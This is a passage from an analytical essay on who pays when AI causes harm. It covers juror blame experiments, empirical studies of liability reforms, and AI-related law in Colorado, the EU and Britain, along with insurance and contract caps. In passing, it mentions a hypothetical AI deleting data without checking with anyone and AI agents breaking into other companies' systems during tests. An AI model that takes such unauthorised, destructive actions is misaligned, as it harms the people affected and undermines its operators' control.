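Participants' reasons varied. One gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting data "without checking with anyone first" and saw no separate fault in the company. This view resembles the argument that the tribunal attributed to Air Canada, and if a court accepted it, nobody would pay for the AI's 65% share. Another participant also gave the AI some of the fault but added that it was up to the company to teach it better. Participants who saw everyday AI systems as more able to plan or feel gave the AI hardly any more fault than others did, so people don't seem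 to blame AI mainly because they think of it as human.

### Where the AI's share of the fault goes

Courts don't ask jurors to assign fault to an AI, so any share they would have given it has to go to someone else. Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for the share that goes to the victim or the user instead of the company. They measure leakage against two benchmarks, and one participant's answers about the novel help to explain both.

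| | Victim | User | Company | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 10% | 35% | 40% | 15% |
| Benchmark 1: company takes the AI's whole share | 10% | 35% | 55% | – |
| Benchmark 2: all three shares grow in proportion | 11.8% | 41.2% | 47.1% | – |
| Second answer | 25% | 45% | 30% | – |

Compared with the first benchmark, the victim's share is 15 points too high and the user's is 10 points too high. The combined excess of 25 points is larger than the AI's original 15% share because the participant also cut the company's share from 40% to 30%. The second benchmark removes the AI's share and scales the remaining 85% up to 100%. Compared with that benchmark, the victim's share is about 13 points too high, the user's 4 points too high and the company's 17 points too low.

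Two other participants gave the same first answer. One moved the AI's whole 15% to the company, so there was no leakage. The other changed the shares to 12%, 41% and 47%, which counts as leakage under the first benchmark but not the second.

Ninety-seven answers gave the AI some fault. Against the first benchmark, 71 (73%) leaked: 31 to the user only, 23 to the victim only and 17 to both. Against the second, 26 of 95 (27%) leaked. The second comparison excludes two answers that put all the fault on the AI, because they left no other shares to scale up.

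If the law treats an AI like the company's employee, the company should absorb the AI's whole share of the fault, and 73% is the relevant figure. But people naturally scale up all the remaining shares when an option disappears, so only the 27% suggests that participants became harsher toward victims and users. Even that figure may be too high, because no comparison group divided the fault twice with the AI still on the list, and some of the changes may just be second thoughts.

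### When jurors know what their percentages cost

In the third phase, an on-screen calculator converted each participant's fault percentages into dollars. About a third of participants worked under comparative fault and several liability, where a small change in fault changes the damages only slightly. The rest learned a rule with a sharp cut-off, such as a 50% bar for victims or joint and several liability for a company at least 51% at fault. Nguyen and colleagues expected participants to adjust their percentages to help the victim.

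Only 10 of 258 answers (3.9%) crossed the cut-off that the participant had just learned about, nine of them in the victim's favour. Among participants who hadn't learned about a cut-off, 3 of 131 answers (2.3%) crossed one anyway. Combining all four cut-off rules, Nguyen and colleagues estimate that the rules raised the proportion of answers favourable to the victim by 3.9 percentage points, with a margin of uncertainty from 0.3 to 7.6.

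The participants who crossed a cut-off didn't mention the money. One raised the company's fault from 10% to exactly 51%, assuming it had led the user to believe the novel would be safe, though the case did not include this detail. Another cut a victim's share from 50% to 49% and gave the same reasons as before.

Real juries seem to react more strongly. In *Jury Nullification in Modified Comparative Negligence Regimes*, Best and Donohue (2012) analysed 823 American jury verdicts from 2001 and 2005. They compared states with pure comparative fault, which has no cut-off, with states that bar victims from recovering damages if they are more than 50% at fault.

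| Victim's share of the fault | Verdicts in states without a cut-off | Verdicts in states with a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 0–39% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| 40–49% | 12.1% | 19.5% |
| Exactly 50% | 16.0% | 20.9% |
| More than 50% | 21.9% | 7.6% |

Most of the states with a cut-off require or allow judges to explain it, so nearly all of those juries probably knew about it. Part of the difference in the last row must come from victims who expected to lose and never went to trial. But the absence of those cases wouldn't push the remaining verdicts towards the cut-off. Among verdicts of 50% or less, 36% of those in states without a cut-off fell between 40% and 50%, compared with 44% in states with one. Best and Donohue therefore seem right that juries adjust the numbers to save victims from getting nothing, although juries probably do this less often than the last row suggests.

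An older experiment suggests why Nguyen and colleagues found so little of this. Leibman, Bennett and Fetter (1998), in *The Effect of Lifting the Blindfold From Civil Juries*, showed 489 students a four-hour video of a trial over a truck that had hit a teenager's car. The students then deliberated in 84 juries for up to two hours. Juries that knew about the cut-off gave the defendants 44.0% of the fault on average, compared with 34.4% for juries that didn't. The entire increase fell on the truck driver's employer, whose share rose from 16.3% to 29.3%, and not on the other defendant, the state of Indiana. However, when informed juries awarded damages, they awarded less, so the average payout was about the same.

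Leibman and colleagues' informed juries had heard the victim's lawyer explain the cut-off and could discuss it. Nguyen and colleagues' participants read a one-paragraph case, worked alone and saw reminders of their previous answers, which probably encouraged them to be consistent. Many had also started with percentages too far from a cut-off for a small adjustment to matter. Nguyen and colleagues' experiment therefore probably underestimates how much jurors in a real trial would adjust their percentages.

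The other findings also come from short stories and online samples, which limits what they can predict. Awad and colleagues' participants never heard an engineer explain why a car had failed to brake, and everyone in Nguyen and colleagues' sample had at least a bachelor's degree. During deliberation, other jurors might correct a juror who wants to give an AI 65% of the fault, or that juror might persuade them to blame the company less.

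### Would joint and several liability fix the leak?

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for everyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI and contributes to the same harm. They note that Nevada and Oregon already make similar exceptions for some kinds of pollution. They mainly argue that victims may go unpaid if blame shifts to users, who usually have less money than AI companies.

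The participant's answer in the table illustrates this. If the user has no money, then under several liability the novelist collects only $30,000 of the $100,000 loss, the company's 30% share. Under joint and several liability, the company would owe $75,000. But if the company had absorbed the AI's whole share, the novelist would have been only 10% at fault and could have collected $90,000. Joint and several liability can't recover the other $15,000, because that blame was shifted to the novelist. It also wouldn't help with the 23 answers in which only the victim's share was too high.

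They also argue, on less secure grounds, that jurors wouldn't invent fault to reach an innocent company's money. They estimate that joint and several liability increases findings that the company was at fault by only 0.6 percentage points, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 7.5. Leibman and colleagues' juries also shifted fault onto a company when a cut-off gave them a reason to. But Nguyen and colleagues cite Valerie Hans's *Business on Trial* (2000), which found no support for the idea that jurors simply go after whoever has the most money, though jurors did hold companies to a higher standard than individuals.

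Joint and several liability suits large companies better than small ones, as in the landfill example. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal could be costly for small developers.

A more direct way to protect victims would be to tell jurors to count the AI's conduct as the company's, as they would an employee's. Nguyen and colleagues discuss the comparison to employees without fully endorsing it. In the example, this jury instruction would leave the novelist with 10% of the fault and the company with 55%. It would be unfair to a company whose AI had only done what a careless user told it to do, so a judge should limit it to conduct that went beyond what the user asked for.

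## What happened when liability rules changed

Nguyen and colleagues want joint and several liability for generative AI mainly so that victims get paid. Experiments with jurors can't show whether it would also prevent harm. Economists have studied the effects of liability rules by comparing accidents or inventions before and after a change in who pays, usually against a similar group that the change did not affect. Their studies cover small aircraft, accidental deaths, childbirth and medical implants, but not AI.

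### Aircraft owners who lost the right to sue

In 1994 Congress ended most product liability claims against the makers of small aircraft once a plane was 18 years old. Manufacturers had been facing lawsuits over planes they had built decades earlier. About 65% of the fleet was already past the limit when the law took effect, and Cessna's chief lawyer estimated in 1997 that new lawsuits had fallen by more than half.

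Helland and Tabarrok (2008) report in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* that accidents became rarer among older planes after liability rules changed. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when somebody else will pay for the harm. Owners who can't sue the manufacturer have more to lose from a crash, so they have more reason to avoid one.

The law makes a good test because manufacturers had designed these planes at least 18 years earlier and could do little to change them, so any improvement had to come mostly from owners and pilots. Helland and Tabarrok followed 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003 and compared planes over and under the age limit, before and after 1994, adjusting for age and model. A plane's yearly chance of an accident fell by about 11%. A separate test, using planes that turned 18 after the law passed, gave almost the same figure. When they repeated the analysis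 as if the law had passed in 1987, they found no fall. The version they published in 2012 put the reduction at 13.6%, according to Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

Owners also retired old planes sooner and cut night flying, which is more dangerous, by about two thirds. To learn about other precautions, Helland and Tabarrok looked at accidents that officials had blamed on weather alone, which should happen to careful and careless pilots alike. In these accidents, pilots of exempt planes had become more likely to wear seat belts, file flight plans and have had a recent inspection.

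The size of the effect is uncertain, since the data are compatible with a fall of about 1% to 20%. The main threat to the result is that older planes may have become safer after 1994 for some other reason. A narrower comparison of 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes showed a fall of about 15%, but it was not statistically significant. Part of the improvement came from people flying less rather than flying more safely.

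The effect on deaths is even less clear. Assuming that fatal crashes fell as much as other accidents, Helland and Tabarrok calculated that the law prevented about 58 deaths a year. But when they separated minor accidents from serious ones, they found a decline only in the minor ones.

This evidence applies best to AI users who, like pilots, control the risk and would suffer the harm themselves. It applies poorly to job applicants whom a hiring tool rejects, because applicants who lose the right to sue can't protect themselves by being more careful. It also doesn't show how protection from liability affects the design of new products. An AI developer can keep updating a model after release, so a similar exemption for older models would remove a reason to fix them.

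Liability can also affect safety by making new products more expensive. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, estimate that rising liability costs cut sales of new small aircraft by 90%, and that the ageing fleet then raised the accident rate by 25% to 35%. A recession and high fuel prices also reduced sales, so liability probably explains only part of the fall. Some buyers turned to homebuilt planes, which crash more often. Similarly, heavy liability for AI developers could push some customers towards free models whose makers are hard to sue.

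### Cutting back joint and several liability

In the 1980s and 1990s, many states cut back joint and several liability, mostly by adopting a fault threshold, commonly 50%, like the one in Texas. This raised the worry that wealthy defendants would take less care and accidents would rise.

By contrast, *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability* (Carvell, Currie and MacLeod, 2009) found that deaths from accidents such as falls, drownings and fires dropped by 2.8% in states that changed the rule, with an uncertainty range of about 1% to 5%. The paper used death certificates from 1981 to 2004 to compare these states with states that had not changed the rule, allowing for each state's existing trend. It excluded car crashes, which many other laws affect, and drug overdoses, which rarely lead to lawsuits. If the 2.8% estimate is right, changing the rule in every state would prevent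 about 1,400 deaths a year.

The reduction was larger where the reform had been in place for more than five years. It was concentrated among young children and people over 65, with no clear change among working-age adults. This suggests that the reduction came more from landlords and others responsible for buildings than from employers.

In an earlier study, *First Do No Harm?*, Currie and MacLeod (2006) examined births from 1989 to 2001 in 25 states whose liability laws changed. They compared births in the same counties before and after each change, using the other states as the comparison group. The table combines the results of both studies and adds a different reform, a cap on damages for pain and suffering.

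| Outcome | After cutting back joint and several liability | After capping damages for pain and suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental deaths, excluding cars and overdoses | 2.8–3.4% lower | No clear change |
| Caesarean sections | About 7% lower | About 5% higher |
| Preventable complications of birth | 13% lower | 6% higher |
| Newborns in poor condition | No clear change | No clear change |

Doctors earned roughly twice as much for caesareans as for normal deliveries, which helps explain why doctors with less to fear from lawsuits performed more caesareans.

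#### Why accidents might fall

A hospital usually employs the nurses but not the doctor, and it has the most money. Under joint and several liability, the hospital could have to pay for the doctor's mistakes, and the doctor could have to pay for a nurse's. Currie and MacLeod argue that the reform tied each party's liability more closely to its own care. Doctors cared less about the money than about the finding of fault, because their insurance premiums did not depend on their own records, but any payment on their behalf went into a national database that hospitals could search.

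Carvell and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for accidental deaths. A wealthy defendant that can reduce its bill by proving someone else's fault has a reason to bring that person into court. Even people who cannot pay damages would rather stay out of court, so they may take more care. The explanation is plausible, but neither study measured who became more careful, and in economic theory such a reform could lead to either more or fewer accidents.

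Of the two reforms in the table, cutting back joint liability changes who pays, while a damages cap reduces the total. Carvell and colleagues found that deaths rose by about 4.5% after another reform that reduced the total, by letting defendants subtract what the victim's insurance had already paid. Together, these results suggest that lawmakers can divide liability more precisely without losing deterrence, but should be wary of reducing total damages.

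#### How far to trust the results

The main difficulty in the childbirth study is that states often changed several rules at once. About 60% of births under a cap on pain-and-suffering damages also took place under the narrower form of joint liability, so their effects are hard to separate. In the study's favour, the reforms had no effect on problems that doctors can't prevent, such as breech births. Another study by Iizuka, which *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* summarises, also found fewer preventable complications after the joint liability reform.

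The result on accidental deaths is less certain. Rubin and Shepherd (2007) also studied non-car accidents and found no significant effect. Carvell and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to their own decisions to exclude overdoses and allow for state trends. Both decisions are reasonable, but the 3% effect depends on them, which is a reason for some caution. Carvell and colleagues also found no effect on car deaths, which reassures them because it suggests that these states were not simply becoming safer in every way. But car crashes lead to many lawsuits, so if the reform made people more careful, it should arguably have reduced those deaths too.

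In AI cases, the wealthy defendant is often the developer, and victims have less reason to sue small integrators and deployers. These studies suggest that making small firms liable for their own share could prevent some harm, which counts against Nguyen and colleagues' proposal. But a deployer often can't fix a model the way a landlord can fix a staircase or a doctor can choose a safer delivery. If only the developer can fix the model, reducing its liability could easily make AI more dangerous. Neither study measured how many victims went unpaid.

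### The supplier that stopped selling

Making a distant supplier liable can have a very different effect. In the 1980s, Vitek made the leading artificial jaw joint in the United States, using about five cents' worth of DuPont polymer in each implant. The implants began to break up inside patients, and Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990. Patients and their spouses, 1,605 claimants in all, then sued DuPont (Galasso and Luo, 2019, *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*). DuPont won every case that went to trial, but defending itself took ten years and cost over $40 million, or about $25,000 per claimant.

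DuPont had told implant makers that its materials were not made for medical use and that they should rely on their own medical judgement. After the lawsuits, it stopped supplying the makers of permanent implants. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992, amid lawsuits over silicone breast implants. In one survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers. Many of the others demanded indemnities and proof that the buyer had enough insurance or assets to honour them.

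Galasso and Luo measured the effect on innovation by comparing patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants so that the failures of those products would not account for the result. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to patents for other devices. Applications for regulatory approval of the highest-risk implants also fell. Patents for the polymers did not fall, probably because suppliers earned nearly all their money outside the implant market.

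The main objection to this conclusion is that implants may have declined for other reasons, such as patients' fears or lawsuits against the implant makers. Galasso and Luo therefore compared American firms with foreign ones, which sold in the same market but could more easily buy materials abroad. Implant patents fell more among American firms, which supports the explanation that those firms had lost their suppliers. Some firms may also have moved research from implants to other devices, but this could explain at most 17% of the fall.

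Galasso and Luo estimate that losing these devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year. The estimate shows that liability can remove a product from the market without making it safer. They did not subtract any injuries the devices would have caused, however, so the lawsuits may still have done more good than harm.

In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which shielded suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or producing the implants. Implant patents recovered gradually four to five years later. Galasso and Luo present this only as an illustration, because they did not isolate the law's effect from other changes in those years. The law may also leave patients with nobody to sue if a small implant maker goes bankrupt.

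Galasso and Luo say the same thing could happen in AI and robotics, where harms are hard to predict and many of the companies building products are small. The closest match to DuPont is a company that sells chips or general-purpose computing, earns little from any one risky use and can't make that use safer. A model developer, by contrast, can change how its model behaves, and AI may be its whole business, so it would be more likely to improve the model or refuse particular customers than to leave the market. Holding developers liable is therefore less likely to make companies withdraw than holding everyone who supplies them liable.

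### Does liability discourage new products in general?

The implant case seems to be unusual. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), Viscusi and Moore compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s. Companies that spent more on liability insurance generally spent more on research. At the average level of liability costs, research spending relative to sales was about 15% higher than it would otherwise have been, but at very high levels the relationship turned negative. One explanation is that liability makes it profitable to invent safer products until liability costs become so high that companies give up on the product.

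The study compared firms and did not examine a change in the law. Companies that invent a lot may face more lawsuits because their products are new, which would produce the same pattern even if liability did not encourage research.

A 2017 study by Galasso and Luo, summarised in their implant paper, provides better evidence for the positive effect. When states reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice claims, companies patented fewer medical devices. Doctors who fear lawsuits probably want equipment that prevents mistakes, so making the deployer liable can lead the developer to innovate. Hospitals liable for errors by medical AI might similarly pay more for a system that flags uncertain results.

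*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2026) examines the effects of lawsuits against leading medical device companies. After the lawsuits, the defendants introduced fewer new products, and so did other companies selling the same kind of device. The decline did not spread to other kinds of device, and the companies did not patent less. A lawsuit over one AI product might therefore slow the introduction of similar products without doing much damage to AI research, although device makers need regulatory approval and most AI developers do not.

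### Early evidence from AI

The evidence on AI itself is much weaker, because nobody has yet compared firms that faced new liability with similar firms that did not. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from ordinary policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it. Insurers have begun to add exclusions for AI. The report also cites a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because of possible errors, but the survey doesn't show that fear of liability caused the delays. Several of the report's contributors work for insurers or for a company that specialises in insuring AI, so they have an interest in showing that businesses need more cover.

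Exclusions resemble DuPont's withdrawal, because an insurer that stops covering a risk no longer has a reason to help its customer reduce it. A deployer without cover may become more careful because it has more to lose, but it may also be unable to pay its victims. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude, for now, losses caused by failures at the companies that supply the underlying models. Three such companies account for over 80% of deployments, so a single fault could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. Under this exclusion, deployers would be uninsured against failures they can do little to prevent.

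Chatbot companies have changed their products after lawsuits. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after Adam Raine's parents sued. In November 2025, while Megan Garcia's case was still pending, Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its characters. That may be the safest response if the company can't make its product suitable for these users, who are its most vulnerable. Both companies were also under pressure from regulators and the press, so it is hard to say how much the lawsuits contributed. Rivals that hadn't been sued are a poor comparison group because they could see that they might be sued next.

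## Statutes and contracts that fix the division in advance

OpenAI and Character.AI changed their products without knowing how a court would divide the blame for a death. Legislators can reduce that uncertainty by deciding in advance who pays. Colorado has done this for discriminatory decisions, the European Union for defective products and Britain for self-driving cars. Many countries did it for nuclear power decades ago. Companies also divide losses by contract, sometimes in ways that undo what legislators intended.

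| Law | Who pays the victim | Who can recover from whom | What the developer gains by taking care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, discrimination | Developer and deployer, each for its own fault | Neither can make the other cover its own fault | A smaller share of the damages |
| EU, defective products | Any manufacturer of the product or of the faulty component, for the whole loss | Whoever paid, from the others | Fewer defects to pay for |
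| Britain, self-driving cars | The car's insurer | The insurer, from anyone legally at fault | Fewer claims from insurers, and permission to keep its cars on the road |
| Nuclear power | The company that runs the plant, usually up to a cap | That company can rarely recover from its suppliers | Almost no saving in damages for a reactor's designer |

### Colorado: each company pays for its own fault

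Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the governor signed the new law on 14 May 2026. It applies from 1 January 2027 to software that materially influences decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, education, health care and essential public services.

Dupree and Bates (2026), in *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*, point out that legislators dropped the earlier law's duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination and its compulsory impact assessments. Most of the remaining duties concern disclosure. Developers must tell deployers the software's purpose and known limits, and deployers must tell people who were turned down what part the software played. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties.

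Victims of discrimination still sue under older laws, but the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* provides that "fault shall be allocated among deployers and developers based on their relative fault". The Act does not expand joint and several liability beyond what existing law allows, so a developer would normally owe only its own share. The Act also settles, for Colorado's own discrimination law, whether a software vendor can be liable at all, which is the question in the *Mobley* litigation.

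A developer is liable under this section only if the deployer used the software in a way that was "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for by the developer". One item on the list is enough, so a vendor can't advertise a tool for rejecting applicants and then disown that use in the manual. But the list leaves out uses that the developer could foresee but did not encourage. Suppose a vendor sells software for choosing employees for training courses and learns that customers are using it to screen job applicants. Foreseeable misuse is a weak excuse in an ordinary product case, as Tesla found, but in Colorado it could be a complete defence to this kind of claim.

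Companies further up the supply chain get even more protection. If an integrator builds a general-purpose model into a hiring tool without the model maker's "actual knowledge", the Act does not treat the maker as a developer. A chatbot that answers consumers' questions can also fall outside the Act if nobody intended it for such decisions and its usage policy forbids them. Model makers therefore have a reason to write the prohibition into their policies and then avoid asking what their customers do. That is a poor incentive, because a bias in the model could reappear in every product built on it.

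Legislators also tried to stop companies from using contracts to avoid this division. A contract term is "contrary to public policy and void" if it indemnifies, or "has the effect of" indemnifying, a developer or deployer for its own part in unlawful discrimination. A developer may still demand an indemnity for uses it did not intend, but only if it gave deployers the required documentation. This exception is probably the Act's best incentive for developers to disclose their software's limits, because the attorney general must usually allow 60 days to correct a violation before suing.

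### The EU: the victim can collect everything from one manufacturer

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. Manufacturers are liable for defects whether or not they were careless. Software now counts as a product, even if customers use it through the cloud, and AI developers count as manufacturers. In Europe, a developer can't avoid liability by arguing that it sells a service, though it might in the United States.

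The new rules cover products first marketed or put into service after 8 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date from 9 December. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but a substantially modified product counts as new, even if the modification comes from a software update or an AI system's continued learning. With less than four months left, only three of the 27 member states (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) had passed the laws that put the directive into effect, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

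If a faulty vision model makes a robot dangerous, the model's developer and the robot's maker are jointly and severally liable. A manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes by showing that someone else was careless, unless that person is the victim. In the warehouse example, the developer would owe the visitor up to $90,000 if the robot was defective, and could then try to recover the warehouse's share under national law.

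In the Tesla case, the same rule would have let the two bystanders collect all their compensation from Tesla, rather than 33% of it, if a European court had found Autopilot defective. Tesla would then have had to pursue the driver for the rest. The directive would thus have made Tesla liable for all the harm without any punitive damages. It protects an injured driver less, because a court may reduce or refuse compensation to a victim who was at fault.

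#### Why ignorance is a weaker defence

Several American rules reward developers for not investigating their own products, which the European rules mostly avoid. In Europe, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, but the test is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, not what its own staff knew. Countries may also remove this defence, and Finland has long excluded it.

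A company also can't easily avoid liability by arguing that its product behaved unpredictably. The directive's preamble states that a company designing a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable" for the harm that results. This closes most of Matthias's responsibility gap for the injuries the directive covers. Courts must also consider foreseeable misuse, such as a user's loss of concentration. A warning label can't make a defective product safe.

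Victims still have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage. But a court can order the manufacturer to hand over evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect was likely. The manufacturer may rebut either presumption. These rules make a developer better off keeping good records than losing them. It was not clear that this was true for Tesla before the sanctions in *Benavides*.

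#### Small software makers

A manufacturer that pays the victim can normally seek repayment from the maker of a defective component. If the component is software from a company that counts as small under EU law (fewer than 50 staff and limited turnover or assets), the manufacturer can agree in the contract never to seek repayment. The victim can still sue the small company for the full amount.

Giving up repayment from a small software developer makes sense for deterrence. The developer could rarely repay a large sum anyway, and the robot's maker has a strong reason to test the component if it knows it will bear the loss. The danger is that the developer may be the only one able to fix the software. A sensible robot maker would therefore give up repayment only in return for access to test results and a promise of prompt updates.

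#### What the directive leaves out

The directive covers death, physical and psychological injury, damage to property that isn't used purely for business, and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover discrimination, invasions of privacy or purely financial losses, so neither Jake Moffatt nor Derek Mobley could have used it. It also does not apply to most deployers, unless they put their own name on the product or substantially modify it.

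The directive would also do little about agents that break into other companies' systems during tests. It doesn't make developers liable for products they never marketed or put into service, and it doesn't cover damage to business data. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for European liability rules, and such incidents are one reason for them.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want it back, and that the Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants a law that also covers testing and development. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. That reply is not very convincing,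 because the AI Act sets safety duties but doesn't compensate anyone, and Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU has delayed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

### Britain: the insurer pays first

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes a self-driving car's insurer pay if the car causes an accident while driving itself, whether or not anybody was careless. Without this rule, a victim might have to prove a software defect against a multinational company, rather than claim on a driver's insurance as they would if a human had been driving. After paying, the insurer can recover the money from whoever was legally responsible, including the manufacturer. The victim's own carelessness can reduce the payment. An insurer may also refuse to cover an owner who altered the software or skipped an update they should have known was critical for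 safety.

This arrangement leaves the argument about software to two companies that can afford experts. An insurer also sees many crashes involving the same model, so it can spot a pattern that one victim would miss. The recovery claim is the weak point, because Britain's product liability statute dates from 1987 and lawyers disagree about whether it covers software that isn't part of a physical product. If insurers can't recover what they pay out, they will raise premiums, and developers will lose money only to the extent that buyers avoid cars that are expensive to insure.

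Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, when an approved car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat, called the "user-in-charge", can't be prosecuted for how it drives. The user must still take over when the car issues a valid request, and remains responsible for things like insurance. A named company, the "authorised self-driving entity", answers for the driving to the regulator, which can fine it or suspend its authorisation. Withholding safety information from the regulator is a crime. Managers can be personally liable for it, and the penalties are heavier if somebody dies.

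The company cannot be charged with careless driving, so it does not simply take over the driver's criminal liability. That seems right, because a fine for one bad turn would matter little to a carmaker, while losing authorisation would take every car of that type off the road. The law also sets the standard that the cars should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

The immunity would not have covered Rafaela Vasquez or George McGee. It applies only to cars that the government has approved to drive without anyone watching the road, and both of them were supposed to be watching it. A person using driver assistance like Autopilot remains fully responsible, but the Act makes it an offence to market such a system in a way that could make people think it drives itself. In 2025 the government planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027, so there is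 no record yet of how well it works.

### Nuclear power: one company answers for everything

Nuclear law goes furthest in choosing a single payer. In the 1950s, companies were reluctant to supply reactors because one accident could ruin them. International treaties and many national laws therefore put all liability on the company that runs the plant. It pays regardless of fault, usually up to a cap, and must carry insurance or other financial cover. Victims know whom to sue and don't have to trace the failure to a particular part.

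The result is similar in the United States, where suppliers can be legally liable but the plant's insurance covers them too. The owner of a large reactor buys $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors must pay up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Each owner therefore has a reason to care how the others run their plants.

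A drawback of making the power company alone liable for nuclear accidents is that reactor designers have little to fear from lawsuits. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, thousands of people sued General Electric, Toshiba and Hitachi, which had supplied the reactors. A Tokyo court rejected the claims in 2016 because Japanese law places all liability on the power company. Safety in reactor design depends instead on regulators and demanding customers.

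#### The case for copying it

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a version of this system for the most advanced AI models. It would apply to events that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer alone would be liable up to a cap, without proof of fault, and would have to buy insurance.

Trout argues that insurance should be compulsory because no developer could pay for a catastrophe, which makes liability alone too weak a threat. Trout also argues that the companies that race ahead are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger. A premium turns an uncertain future loss into a bill that even an overconfident company has to pay now. Trout expects insurers to inspect developers, fund safety research and lobby for stricter rules, because they would have to pool their money and so would share the benefits. Nuclear insurers do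 send engineers to inspect plants. The American nuclear industry's self-regulatory body once had a utility's chief executive removed by telling the board about warnings he had ignored.

Trout borrows the structure from nuclear law but reverses its most important choice. Nuclear law protects the designer and puts liability on the company that uses the design, whereas Trout would make the designer liable instead. For AI this is probably the better choice, because a deployer can't retrain a model and has less effect on safety as the model becomes more autonomous. But, as in the $100 million example, sole liability for the developer leaves deployers with no financial reason to monitor. The rule should at least let developers recover money from a deployer that switched off a safeguard.

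The bigger difficulty is funding. Trout suggests that raising the cap far above a figure like $200 billion would not make developers any more careful. A sum of $200 billion is about 12 times what the American nuclear system can provide, and most of that system's money comes from other reactor owners after an accident, not from an insurer. Only a handful of leading AI developers could share a loss. Insurers also know much more about reactors, which stay in one place and change slowly, than about models that developers replace every few months. Trout expects governments to cover what the market can't, in which case taxpayers would carry much of the risk unless developers paid for the coverage.

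### When contracts undo the division

Most business customers buy AI on standard terms. The commercial terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 limited each side's liability, with some exceptions, to what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. Both companies also promised to defend business customers against claims that the model's output infringed copyright. It makes sense for the developer to bear that risk, because it chose the training data and the customer can't inspect it. But neither company made a similar general promise about injuries or discrimination.

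Like an indemnity, a liability cap doesn't bind an injured stranger, so its effect depends on whom the victim sues. Suppose a small company pays €50,000 a year for a model, under a contract that caps the developer's liability at that amount, and builds the model into a medical device. A defect in the model causes the device to injure a patient, whose loss is €1 million. If the patient sues the developer, the developer owes the full €1 million under the EU directive, despite the cap. If the patient sues the device maker and the cap holds, the device maker can recover only €50,000 from the developer, or 5% of the loss.

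It is unclear whether courts would enforce the cap. The directive's ban on contractual limits protects only the injured person, and national law governs claims between companies. But legislators wrote a special rule letting small software makers avoid repayment, which would be largely pointless if every developer could do the same by contract. National courts will probably have to decide. Until then, large developers gain from their caps whenever victims sue the better-known company that sold the finished product.

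It is unclear whether Colorado's ban on indemnities also covers contractual caps on a vendor's liability. If the applicant sues both companies, each owes its own share and a cap makes no difference. A cap matters if the employer pays the whole judgment and then tries to recover the vendor's share. The employer could argue that a very low cap effectively holds the vendor harmless, which the Act forbids. The vendor would reply that the Act doesn't restrict other commercial terms. The employer's argument seems stronger when the cap covers only a tiny fraction of the vendor's share. Vendors may also insure themselves or add their expected damages to their fees.

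In Britain, a liability cap in the contract between a carmaker and its software supplier shouldn't block a motor insurer's claim for an injured person's loss, because the insurer is not a party to that contract. The cap would only affect which of the two companies finally pays.

Contracts have the most power over losses that no statute covers. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses from its AI agent. The EU directive makes a company that sells an agent under its own brand liable for injuries, but not for lost money, so it would not override such a term. Customers would have to rely on contract and consumer law. They can do little to prevent these losses because they can't test the agent or see how it reaches its decisions.

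### No general federal law in the United States

Congress has not passed a general law on who pays for harm caused by AI. Two unenacted Senate bills from 2025 take opposite approaches. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products, let victims sue developers in federal court and restrict contract terms that limit developers' liability. The RISE Act, from Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers from many lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided the developers publish information about how the systems work and where they fail. Like Colorado, it would reward disclosure. But a doctor who knows a system's error rate still can't tell which of its answers are wrong, so disclosure alone is a weak reason to excuse the developer.

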